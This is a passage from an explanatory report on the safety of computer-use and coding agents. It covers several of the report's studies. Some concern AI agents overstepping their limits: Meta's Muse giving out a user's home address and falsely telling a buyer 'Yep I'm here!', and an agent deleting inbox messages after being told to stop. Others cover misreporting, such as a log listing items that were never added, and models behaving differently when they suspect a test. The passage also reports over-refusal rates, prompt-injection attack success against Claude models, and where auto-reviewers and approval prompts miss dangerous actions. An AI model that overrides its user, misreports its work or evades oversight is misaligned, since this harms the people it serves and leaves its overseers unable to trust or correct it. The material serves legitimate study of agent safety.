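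The change was much larger in coding. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions on the same 40 scenarios, again for models with thinking on.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
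| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Almost all the results in the older column would have looked reassuring a few months earlier. Opus 5 had scored 0.56% in July. Fable 5.1's results are harder to interpret because every successful attack by the stronger version came when Opus 4.8 was answering in its place. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

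Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive. The attacker practiced on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with each failure. The 91% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a forecast. But a criminal can subscribe to the same product and practice attacks on their own account, so the victim may see only an attack that has already worked there.

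The stronger attacker was built for coding, and the near-zero results for graphical screens come from the older attacker. In July, Opus 5's attack success rates on the two surfaces were almost identical, at 0.56% and 0.54%, but only coding has since been tested against the stronger attacker. That attacker might do less well on screens, where an agent can take in less text at a time. Until it is tested there, the 0.07% figure for Fable 5.1 is best read as the success rate of one known attacker.

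Outside researchers have also hijacked products that scored well in tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time after asking it to summarize a web page. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed. This result doesn't contradict the zeros in the browser table, because those are for a browser agent in Cowork, not a coding agent.

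Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. If a model acts more carefully when it detects a possible test, a low attack rate could partly reflect that extra care.

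Even without an adaptive attacker, zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios don't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, and an attacker would look for situations the scenarios don't cover. Even a small rate can affect many users of a popular product. If a million users' agents each met one attack and 0.07% of the attacks succeeded, 700 agents would be hijacked.

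In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's zero in 129 scenarios is compatible with that view, because it concerns one product, with its safeguards on, against a limited set of attacks, while OpenAI's statement covers every attack that someone might still invent. The coding evidence supports OpenAI's caution, since a model that had almost stopped failing began to fail again when the attacker improved. A user whose agent can send money therefore needs protection that still works after an injection succeeds, such as limits on the agent's permissions or a design in which untrusted content can't change its plan.

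## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Even when nobody is attacking, an agent can delete the wrong files, reveal a home address or help its own user stalk someone. On OS-Blind, a test made up only of innocent requests, Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm in 48% of tasks, and most other agents did so in more than 90%. The researchers deliberately chose dangerous situations, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

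### Four ways to cause harm

Sometimes the agent misreads the screen. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. This is a grounding error, and the model's developer is best placed to make such errors rarer. The program's developer can limit the damage by moving deleted files to a trash folder. The user can do little except keep a backup.

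An agent can also read the screen correctly but misunderstand the request. A user who asks it to clean up the Downloads folder may want only the old installers deleted, but the agent deletes everything, including the only copy of a signed lease. Jones and colleagues found that vague clean-up requests repeatedly led agents to delete too much. The user could have been more specific, but nobody lists every file they want to keep. An agent trained to move files aside instead of deleting them, or to ask first, would have avoided the loss with little extra effort.

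In other cases the agent does the job and also changes something it shouldn't. While setting up an account with limited rights on a computer, one agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, which made it easier to break into. Whoever installed the agent could have denied it control over machine-wide settings, and the model's developer could have trained the model to change only what the request required. Jones and colleagues trace the error to a slight ambiguity in the instruction, so there is no sharp line between misunderstanding a request and exceeding it.

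Finally, the agent may do what a malicious user asks, such as compiling a former partner's posts, photographs and whereabouts into a daily report. The person harmed isn't there to object, so the agent's provider or the websites the agent visits have to stop it.

Better models solve only part of this problem. A more accurate agent will click Delete by mistake less often, but it will also compile a more complete report on a user's former partner.

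### Ordinary wording with bad results

Jones and colleagues built a system called AutoElicit to search for innocent-looking instructions that lead an agent to cause harm. It starts with a harmless OSWorld task. A model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and changes the instruction slightly. The agent then carries out the new version on a test desktop. If no harm results, the system rewords the instruction again, for up to ten rounds, while other models check that the instruction still looks innocent.

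Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually did something harmful in 72.5% of these searches on operating-system tasks and in 60.8% on tasks that span several programs. With the original wording, it had caused no harm in five runs of each task. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 85% and 87%, respectively. An automated evaluator judged the harm, and human reviewers agreed with about 80% of the harms they checked.

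These percentages measure how easily a deliberate search finds a harmful phrasing, not how often users would write one by accident. Most successful searches needed more than one rewording. The problem wasn't limited to one model, though. When the researchers gave 117 of the phrasings to seven other agents, between 35% and 54% led to harm at least once in three runs, depending on the agent. A product with millions of users will probably receive some requests like these by chance.

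### How OS-Blind works

Ding and colleagues published OS-Blind in April 2026. The user's instruction is harmless in all 300 of its tasks. In 159 tasks, the agent encounters something dangerous, such as a phishing page, an illegal website or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, carrying out the task does harm, for example when the agent forwards a document that contains passwords to someone outside the company.

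Two experts wrote every task by hand, and the whole benchmark took more than 1,000 hours of work. The tasks run on OSWorld's virtual desktop, and the agents see only screenshots. Real phishing sites disappear quickly, so the researchers built copies. They also built an imitation of Gmail. A model wrote misleading text for the pop-ups to suit what the agent was doing.

Annotators specified which actions would count as harmful in each task. For example, opening a phishing page is safe, but submitting personal details to it is harmful. GPT-4o then judged each run against the annotation. Human experts checked its verdicts on two systems and agreed closely, with scores of 0.945 and 0.864 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. The pop-up tasks are judged by the position of the click alone, without GPT-4o.

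Each agent tried every task three times, and a task counted toward the rate if any run caused harm. Ding and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but many of the tasks have no attacker, so the table lists it as a harm rate.

| Agent | Danger in the environment | Harm from carrying out the task | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 96.2% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
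| CoAct-1 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |

OpenCUA and EvoCUA are open-source models. CoAct-1 is a framework in which one model plans and another operates the screen.

All these figures are higher because they count the worst of three runs. Opus 4.5 caused harm in at least one run on 144 tasks and in all three runs on 89 of them, so a single run would have caused harm on 36% to 42% of tasks on average.

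The Claude models date from 2025, but a newer model isn't necessarily safer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a harm rate of 95% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. That model is better at computer use than Sonnet 4.5, completing 73.3% of OSWorld tasks to Sonnet's 62.9%. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it's unknown how they would do on OS-Blind.

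### Why safety training didn't trigger

When the Claude models refused an OS-Blind task, they almost always did so at the first step, when the agent has only a harmless instruction and often an ordinary-looking screen. If nothing seems wrong, the agent starts work and rarely reconsiders when it later reaches a fake login form or an abusive message. Harm rates fell substantially when the researchers rewrote the instructions to state a malicious purpose, so the models can recognize many of these harms when the purpose is explicit. The open-source models never explicitly refused a task when they worked alone.

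Ding and colleagues read the runs to find what the Claude models had missed. In the code-injection tasks, the agents followed a project's written instructions and ran its setup script without opening it first. In the harassment tasks, Opus 4.5 read abusive messages word for word and sent them on anyway. It also identified a website as a gambling platform and wrote a trading guide for it. The researchers conclude that its training covers writing harmful content but not helping to deliver it.

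Stronger reasoning did help when the danger was disguised. The pop-ups fooled Opus 4.5 in 44% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Opus often recognized that a supposed browser dialog was fake, while Sonnet treated it as real.

Dividing the work between models made Sonnet 4.5 much less safe. The researchers took 43 tasks that it had refused when working alone and replaced the user's instructions with the subtasks that CoAct-1's planner had written. Sonnet's harm rate was 79.1% with the subtasks, compared with 27.9% when they reran the original instructions. A subtask such as typing a username looks harmless by itself, and the list doesn't show why the user wanted it done. Planners also refuse less when they divide the work finely. In a sample of 80 tasks, the planner refused 15 when it had to hand over the whole job at once, but only 5 when each subtask was limited to two steps.

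Telling an agent to watch for harm had uneven results. On 50 tasks where Opus 4.5 had caused harm every time, a safety instruction in the system prompt cut its harm rate to 50%. The same instruction lowered Sonnet 4.5's rate from 98% to 84% and made no difference to EvoCUA-8B's. MirrorGuard, a monitoring system that rewrites an agent's reasoning when it detects a risk, lowered EvoCUA-8B's rate from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, so some of that reduction came from refusing tasks altogether.

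### Is the benchmark fair to the agent?

OS-Blind includes 64 phishing tasks and 50 pop-up tasks in which someone is trying to deceive the user or the agent. The phishing tasks differ from prompt injection because the user's own request leads the agent into danger, and no stranger's instruction has to override it. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) argues that the two situations exercise different parts of a model's safety training. An agent can therefore ignore hostile instructions on a web page and still do badly on OS-Blind. *OSGuard* (2026) comes closer to testing pure accidents, because it uses ordinary tasks with no malicious instruction and no overt attacker.

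Some OS-Blind tasks hold the agent to a standard that many people would fail or reject. Developers routinely run setup scripts they haven't read. Gambling is legal in many places, so a user who asks for a guide to a betting site may want exactly that. People also have good reasons to forward abusive messages, for instance to a lawyer.

But these objections barely affect the overall result. Without the code-injection, risky-finance and harassment tasks, which make up 45 of the 300, Opus 4.5's harm rate falls from 48% to about 44%, and Sonnet 4.5's stays at about 73%. Most of the remaining harms would upset almost any user, such as an agent typing their password into a fake login page. The agent may be the only one looking at that page, so it seems reasonable to expect it to notice that the page is fake. Whether it does worse than a careful human assistant is a separate question, since people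 fall for phishing too.

The scoring is less fair as a way of ranking agents, because any run without harm counts as safe, even if the agent just got lost. As Kang and colleagues point out, an agent that avoids the danger and finishes the job gets the same score as one that refuses or fails by accident. OpenCUA-72B, for example, did slightly better than its smaller version on the system-sabotage tasks, but Ding and colleagues attribute this to hallucination rather than restraint.

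Earlier benchmarks were more reassuring. OS-Harm, from 2025, has 150 tasks covering deliberate misuse, prompt injection and unsafe mistakes during ordinary work. Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 9.0% of them and Opus 4.5 in 9.3%. Many of the misuse requests state their harmful purpose openly, which makes them easier to refuse, so a low rate of harm on OS-Harm is weak evidence that an agent will handle innocent requests safely.

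RiOSWorld, also from 2025, has 492 tasks and separates risks in the user's request from risks in the environment. Ding and colleagues criticize it because some of its pop-ups stay open after the agent clicks the close button. An agent that makes the right decision can therefore still fail, which inflates the measured risk.

### Refusing users with bad intentions

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of 112 malicious computer-use tasks. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. A separate coding test pairs 61 malicious requests with 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it may add in its products.

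| Model | Malicious computer-use tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the 112 tasks and went along with about 16. Opus 5 refused the most on computer-use tasks and the least in coding, so a model's refusal rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

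Stricter models can also turn away more legitimate work. Sonnet 5 failed to help with 3.1% of the permitted coding requests, about ten times Opus 5's rate. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refuses more often. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones. All the permitted requests were borderline, so an ordinary user should get fewer refusals than these figures imply.

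Anthropic's card has no matching set of permitted tasks for computer use. This matters because harmful and permitted requests can look alike on screen. Collecting someone's public posts may be stalking or a journalist's background research, and a model could easily reach a 100% refusal rate by refusing both.

The filters around the model cause further refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. These filters target hacking and biology, so they would probably do little to stop someone from tracking a former partner.

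Kang and colleagues measured how much refusal training reduces task completion. They trained a small open model on 2,740 recorded runs. Some showed it how to complete ordinary tasks, some showed it how to work around a danger and still finish, and only 81 showed it when to refuse.

| Training runs | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-Blind tasks without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
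| Ordinary tasks and workarounds | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |

Adding the 81 refusals reduced completed work by about 3.5 points and raised the share of tasks without harm fivefold. Replacing the workarounds with more refusals reduced completed work by another 6.5 points, with almost no further gain. Examples of finishing a risky job safely therefore seem worth collecting for agents that mostly serve honest users. The 66.3% includes refusals as well as safely finished tasks.

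### Three incidents with Meta's Muse

In September 2026, the YouTuber Matt Robb let Meta's Muse agent manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse controlled his conversations with buyers and had his home address. It accepted a low offer for a keyboard and gave the buyer the address, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. When the buyer arrived at Robb's building after a 30-minute drive, Muse told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer waited 23 minutes, left and gave Robb a bad rating, according to Narváez's *Muse, IA de Meta, reveló la dirección de un usuario*.

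Robb learned of this late that night. He could relist the keyboard at the old price, and perhaps persuade the buyer to change the rating, but he couldn't take back the address. He noted that he was lucky to live in an apartment with security.

Sharing an address was part of the job, since a seller who offers pickup has to give one out eventually, but Muse did it too early and without asking. Muse is supposed to get explicit authorization before it handles information such as a home address. That safeguard would have prevented the harm if it had worked. Meta's David Singleton said the company was examining its records, and that in similar earlier reports the software had acted on users' instructions and with their consent. Robb insists he never authorized Muse to share his address.

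In the second incident, a Meta employee was using Muse on her own phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She hadn't connected Muse to other apps. A colleague found that, on Android, Muse had permission to read notifications by default. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but a notification can display the text once it arrives. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that Reuters reproduced the access with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit. Meta said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The employee can switch the permission off, but Muse has already read her sister's message.

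In the third case, Muse may have invented information rather than disclosed it. Another Meta employee got an unprompted message from Muse listing balances at two banks. He had never shared a bank account with Muse, and he feared the figures were someone else's. Meta said that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made up the content. The employee couldn't tell from the message whether the balances were real. He could ignore them if they were invented, and no one's privacy would have suffered, but if they were real, their owner couldn't get that information back and might never learn that it had leaked.

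Meta called the examples in the Reuters report isolated incidents. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behavior by Muse. The posts show that such failures happen but not how often, because an app with more than 10 million downloads would produce some complaints even if failures were rare.

### What can be undone

The same slip can cost a minute or a job, depending on whether someone can reverse it and whether they notice in time.

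| Action | What can reverse it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting a file | Trash folder, earlier version or backup | A command bypassed the trash, or the agent deleted the backup too |
| Changing a security setting | Restoring the old setting | Someone exploited the change first |
| Sending a message | Recall, on some services | The recipient has already read it |
| Making a payment | Cancellation, refund or card dispute | The recipient keeps the money and the bank can't recover it |
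| Revealing a password | Changing it | Someone used it first |
| Revealing a home address | Nothing short of moving | – |

The prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan ran for Anthropic treats four kinds of harm as irreversible: leaks of private data, destruction of data, system compromise and unintended payments. Destroyed data may be only an inconvenience, though, if the user has a recent backup that the agent can't reach. Restoring last night's copy still loses today's work. If the user's account can open a connected backup disk, the agent usually can too, and a folder that syncs with the cloud may copy the deletion to every other device.

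Undo commands protect less than they seem to. Many programs clear their undo history when they close, and that history may never include changes the agent makes to a file from the command line. Reversing a change also doesn't prove that it did no harm. If an agent makes a private folder public and corrects the mistake ten minutes later, the folder looks untouched, but a stranger may have copied its contents. Kang and colleagues therefore check for harm after every action when they build training tasks, not only at the end.

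Messages, payments and disclosures are harder to reverse because someone else then has the information or money. An agent can do most of the work and stop before the final step, leaving an email in the drafts folder or a full shopping cart at the checkout. If Muse had only drafted its reply to the keyboard buyer, Robb could have removed the address and raised the price before anyone else saw them. But someone has to come back and finish the job, and a buyer who waits too long for an answer may go elsewhere.

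## When should the agent ask, and do people check what they approve?

An agent should ask its user before the few steps that are hard to undo and rarely otherwise, because people stop reading requests that come too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an auto-reviewer, an AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The study is good evidence against asking about everything, but weaker evidence for letting a model decide what a computer-use agent may click, because it used only text commands.

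### From approving a plan to taking over

| Form of supervision | When the user steps in | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Before the agent starts | A misunderstood request | Anything the agent meets along the way |
| Approving an action | Before a single step | A wrong recipient or amount | Harm that builds up over several steps |
| Watching a live view | While the agent works | A visible detour | Whatever happens while the user looks away |
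| Pausing | When something looks wrong | Further damage | Steps the agent has already taken |
| Taking over | At a login, payment or obstacle | Mistakes in that step | What the agent does afterward |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan and wait for the user to accept or reject it. Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, also lets the user edit the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user buying museum tickets who tells the agent to prefer the museums' own websites to resellers. The user can also take over the browser at any point, and has to approve the payment.

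To let a person approve a single action, the software must hold that action until the person answers. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's Gemini models can attach a signal called require_confirmation to an action, and Google tells developers to prompt the user whenever it appears. Developers have to build that prompt themselves. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, the request goes to someone the business chose in advance.

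Telling an agent to ask first is much weaker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop.

Gemini for Mac, which gained computer use in November 2026, combines several of these forms. Infobae reports that the agent works in an isolated window and shows a live preview in the chat. The user can pause it at any time. It stops at logins and payments, and asks before other sensitive actions. Google warns that the agent can still delete files permanently or share them by mistake. It makes temporary backups of files it changes, but removes them after 24 hours or when a new task begins.

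The isolated window leaves the user's own screen and cursor free for other work, so the user will often be looking at something else when the preview shows a mistake.

### Where Fara-1.5 stops

Microsoft trained its browser agent Fara-7B to always stop at critical points, such as the last step of a payment or the button that submits a form, and leave that step to the user. Its successor, Fara-1.5, learned to stop, ask and complete the step if the user agrees.

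Awadallah and colleagues sort tasks by what the user has already provided:

- permission for the irreversible action
- all the details of the task, such as travel dates
- all the personal information the task requires, such as an email address

Each of the three can be present or missing, which gives eight types of critical point. If a user writes only "Please book me a flight", the agent should ask for the missing details page by page, then ask permission before submitting. If the original request includes every detail and adds "Submit it", the user has already given permission, and the agent should finish without pausing.

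An AI judge classified each practice task used to build the training data, and a further check rejected any run in which the agent crossed a critical point without approval. Much of this practice couldn't be done on live websites, because the agent could have bought a real ticket when a simulated user said "yes". Microsoft therefore built six imitation sites, including an email service and a marketplace, and reset their databases between runs.

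Fara-1.5's benchmark scores don't measure how reliably it stops at critical points. No user is present during those tests, so the test software answers every question with a fixed message telling the agent to continue without crossing a critical point. Stopping is also a learned behavior rather than a control outside the model, so an agent that misreads the page or follows injected instructions can continue past a critical point.

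### Sixty approvals or three

Suppose an agent needs 60 steps to file an expense claim, and three of them are hard to reverse: sharing a folder of receipts, writing to a manager and submitting the claim. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about 7.9 seconds per request. At that pace, approving all 60 steps would take about 8 minutes, and approving only the three that are hard to reverse would take about 24 seconds.

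Careful reading takes longer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 33 seconds to answer the most informative request tested. At that pace, 60 requests would take 33 minutes and three would take about 100 seconds. A user who sees only the three important requests can therefore spend four times as long on each as someone who clicks quickly through all 60, and still finish in about a fifth of the time.

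For short jobs, approving every step defeats the purpose of having an agent. People finish a typical task from the first OSWorld benchmark in about two minutes. If an agent needs thirty steps for the same task, approving them at 7.9 seconds each takes about four minutes.

It is hard to choose which actions should need the user's approval. If the agent misjudges what a button does, it can press it without asking. Asking only before irreversible actions would also miss some risks, since opening a private file changes nothing on the computer but may expose its contents. Chen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how to supervise each kind of consequential action, including payments, deletions, permission changes and outside messages. For low-risk navigation, they think a log and a check afterward may be enough.

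### What a request has to show

Users can't sensibly answer "Allow a click at (640, 400)?" because they need to know what the click will do, who will receive something, how much money is involved and which data will leave the computer. When Muse was about to answer the keyboard buyer, Matt Robb would have learned very little from "Send this message?", but he would probably have said no to "Accept the lower offer and give this buyer your home address?"

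Coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. A user who approves the command python3 setup.py, for example, authorizes whatever that script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that requests could show whether the user can recover from the action.

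Users can't always spot harm from a description of the agent's next step, even an accurate one. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. Because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, the user can spot the problem only by connecting the attachment to what the agent did several steps earlier.

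Their experiment gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
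| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. Even with the best request, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions and refused one in seven of the safe ones. Real users would probably do worse, because half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, while almost no actions in daily use are.

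The facts in an approval request also have to come from a record of the action itself. If the agent writes the request, a hijacked agent can describe a harmful step as harmless. Hossain and colleagues take the file and recipient from separate monitoring software, and check again if either changes after the user approves. For an agent that clicks, the software would also have to identify the control under the pointer.

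### How people answer in practice

People were approving requests without checking them before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2012 in which few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, by Anthropic's count. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. Most of the commands are presumably fine, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Plans may get more attention because they are rarer and easier to understand, or users may have more opinions about them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

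In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they had chosen "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

In Anthropic's tester study, people's attention declined within a single session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the 60-step expense claim, the most important request is the final one, to submit the claim, and a user who has approved every earlier step is least likely to read it.

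The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the 13.6% may understate how well people guard their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the alternative. Neither objection explains the decline as easily, though boredom with a paid test could account for part of it.

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by having an agent make many harmless requests before a harmful one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the user as a reviewer who tires, and concludes that asking the user to make too many decisions can make an agent less safe.

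In Yan's study, people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands, and 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve every action approved those seven 40% of the time, including some purchases and some reading of private messages. Approval wasn't always a mistake, since 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

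People can also miss errors while watching an agent work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 employees of a large technology company three tasks to run at the same time in Magentic-UI. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result despite the person's supervision. When one participant added side dishes to a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

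The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but didn't make their final answers meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A test this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

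*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found much the same among 36 people who oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A possible explanation, from *Are You Sure?* (2026), is that people who delegate a task tend to check whether it is done rather than whether it is safe.

Supervision still does some good. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent avoided more of the manipulative web designs, such as trick questions, but they focused on the agent's path and became less aware of the designs. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of supervision affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected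 them. This favors systems that prevent problematic actions over systems that rely on users to catch them.

Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). These developers also set limits beforehand and reviewed the finished work.

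### Testing permission designs with simulated users

Studies with people are slow and usually compare only a few designs. In July, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) released *Janus*, a system that compares many designs automatically. Researchers can plug different permission assistants, the components that decide how to involve the user, into an agent called Janus-Core. Janus-Harness runs the tests. The team built six assistants and tried them in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, programs that answer permission requests in place of a person.

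Brigham and colleagues found that user input was critical and could greatly strengthen privacy and security. In one of the paper's examples, the sender of an email asks the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and often only the user can tell. The paper also found that an AI model can reduce the user's mental effort by helping with decisions, and that designers have to allow for fatigue. No assistant was best in every setting. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one.

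Researchers can use synthetic responders to test how a design performs if users tire, but not to measure how quickly real users tire. Janus is therefore most useful before human trials, for ruling out designs that fail even under favorable assumptions.

### How an auto-reviewer decides

Anthropic has described its auto-reviewer, part of Claude Code's auto mode, in the most detail. In the version from its engineering post, an action passes through these steps:

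1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder. The reviewer never sees these.
2. For other actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read.
3. It gives a quick yes or no, and blocks when in doubt.
4. If it blocks the action, it looks again and reasons about it before deciding.
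5. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user decides.

For example, a user asks the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent finds a job with a similar name and tries to delete it. The reviewer should block this, because the user didn't name that job and it may belong to someone else.

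Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and hiding what the agent has read keeps injected instructions away from the reviewer. The second protection can't work in the same way for an agent that works through the screen, because the reviewer has to judge a click by looking at the screen or a label taken from it, and an attacker may have written the text there.

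### How often auto-reviewers miss

The second look reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raises misses from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real cases in which Claude had gone too far. At 0.4%, about one 60-step task in five would hit a false alarm if the reviewer saw every step, and the agent would usually have to retry only once. The 17% is less certain because the set has only 52 cases, and the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

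| What the reviewer faced | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Real cases in which Claude went too far | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its tasks made the user's goal clear but left the scope or the risk open, such as which of several old files to clean up. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) got through, and the system blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. Many of the misses were file edits, which the reviewer never saw. The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and deliberately hard cases, so 81% isn't the rate in everyday use.

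Together, the rows suggest that an auto-reviewer is good at recognizing danger but much worse at judging permission. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion because, in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted a vague or earlier approval as consent. Ordinary requests are often vague, so this weakness will matter outside tests.

There is less evidence about OpenAI's reviewer. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when Codex ran with full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review on. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on the recent models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so little of that result is due to auto mode's reviewer.

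Reviewer models have done poorly at judging clicks. *OSGuard* gave them the user's instruction, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and a proposed action. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of actions correctly, but it was right only half the time on tasks with a hidden hazard, such as unrelated browsing history that the agent should leave alone. When it supervised an agent through 45 such tasks, the number that ended unsafely fell from 17 to 15, and it stopped one run that would have gone well. Newer models are better, so repeating the test with one might show a larger benefit.

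### Should a model answer most of the requests?

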